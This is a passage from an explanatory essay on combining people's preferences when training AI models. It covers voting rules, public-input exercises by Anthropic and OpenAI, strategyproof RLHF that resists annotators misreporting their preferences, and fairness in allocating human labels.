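Even when responses score only 1 or 0, the rules give different results if one type accepts exactly what a smaller type rejects. A model asked for an explicit story must either write it or decline, and a milder story may please neither side. Maximising the average then always favours the larger type, while maximin and minimax regret would have the model write the story half the time. Most prompts have an answer everyone can accept, but that helps little if the same people lose on all the others.

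### Who decides

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide these decisions, because standard training already combines people's preferences in an opaque and often flawed way. They propose making this step explicit. A developer could ask several people to rank the same responses, combine the rankings by a stated voting rule, and train on the result. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulate a sample that matches the affected population, and combine the predicted ratings. Under the second proposal, the weight given to different people's preferences doesn't depend on who happened to do the labelling, provided the predictions are accurate for people who rarely appear in the data.

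They expect an explicit process to be fairer and to win broader support. A developer can use the theory to learn what each rule guarantees and what it gives up, but somebody still has to choose the rule. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting methods produce three different winners.

So far, AI companies have made that choice themselves, with some advice from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the resulting principles with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier language model had been fine-tuned on principles from the public.

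OpenAI ran its exercise in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to every prompt. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by participants' feedback, postponed others, and rejected some because of its principles or because they weren't feasible. It has since listed such exercises among the ways of gathering public feedback that it is investing in.

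An agreement rate of 80% could mean that everyone agrees with the Model Spec on four prompts in five, or that four people in five agree with it on every prompt and one in five never does. In the second case, those who disagree would be a persistent minority. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so the exercise did not test any rule for settling conflicts. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

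The public may want more than an advisory role. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions, but the questions were about hopes, fears and regulation. People who agree that the government should protect privacy may still disagree about what a chatbot should say about abortion.

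### Misreporting preferences

Some people may stop giving honest feedback once they know it shapes a model. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that this person thinks is right. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases, so the lie would not change it.

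People can also mislead a method that only asks them to choose between responses. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who misrepresent their tastes when they choose. In an example adapted from the paper, Ann cares only about brevity and Bob only about humour. One response is worth half a point to each of them. Another is worth three-quarters of a point to Ann and nothing to Bob. If both choose honestly, a developer who maximises the average picks the first. But if Ann consistently chooses against humour, the developer concludes that she gets nothing from the first response and picks the second. Ann gains a quarter of a point and Bob loses half a point.

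Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is open to manipulation too. For one method that maximises average reward, they show that in the worst case a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost worthless to the group.

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, so with 100 annotators it could lose 99% of that reward. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem about voting. As the paper presents the theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person can be disastrous if that person slightly prefers something that is useless to everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be bad.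 Real populations rarely match the worst case, but more data would not remove the problem.

They also propose a compromise based on the median:

1. Estimate separately how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a response, such as length or humour.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights instead of the mean.
3. Allow for errors in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margin of error.

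Someone whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by claiming an even higher one. The method also requires that the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently. If every annotator makes n comparisons and there are d features, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most

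√(d/k) + k √(d/n).

More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. When the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

This guarantee relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more people take part. In the earlier example of a joke that offends one user in ten, the median weight on jokes is mildly positive however offended the minority is, so the model tells the joke. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying weights are, so people gain nothing by exaggerating a loss, but a loss that really is large also counts no more than a small one.

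How much a developer should worry about manipulation depends on who gives the feedback. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to care how the model turns out, but an organised campaign responding to an open consultation has plenty of reason to skew its answers, and could also take part many times under different names. Inviting a random sample of people, as pollsters do, makes both kinds of manipulation harder without changing the training method.

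### Spending labels on poorly served people

Even with honest annotators and well-chosen groups, a developer can afford only a limited number of human labels. The developer can save money by having a language model predict each person's choices from a description of that person, and asking people directly about only some of the comparisons. But the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the allocation of human labels as a question of fairness in its own right.

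They give each person i a score U_i, which equals 1 minus the average squared error in that person's labels. A human label counts as having no error. The developer then maximises a welfare function of these scores from the same inequality-averse family as before, with γ for aversion to inequality. The value of one more human label for person i is approximately proportional to

(expected error removed) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(−γ),

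where w_i is any extra weight the developer gives to a chosen group. At γ = 6, the value in the main experiments, removing the same error is worth about 1.8 times as much for someone with a score of 0.77 as for someone with a score of 0.90.

The developer doesn't know the errors in advance, so the method estimates them by comparing a small model's predictions with those of three larger ones. If the small model gives a 90% probability that someone prefers the first response and the larger models give 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If the larger models also give 90%, the expected error is only 0.09, and a human label would probably be wasted.

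Ding and colleagues tested this on invented people, whose synthetic choices stood in for human labels, and could label 20% of the comparisons. For the African personas, the average score of the worst-predicted tenth rose from 77% to 87%, compared with 82% when they chose comparisons at random. DPO training on the mixed labels then achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set of correct labels. Every person contributed the same number of comparisons, so better labels made a group's data more accurate without giving the group more influence.

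The choice of priorities strongly affected the labels. With no aversion to inequality, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population directed more than a third of the budget to that group and raised its score by nine or ten percentage points, but lowered the average score and the scores of the worst-predicted people. The priorities had little effect on the trained models. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities, each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points, while choosing labels by this method instead of at random improved the measures by at least 0.37 points. In these tests, finding the comparisons that the small model was likely to get wrong helped more than deciding whom to favour.
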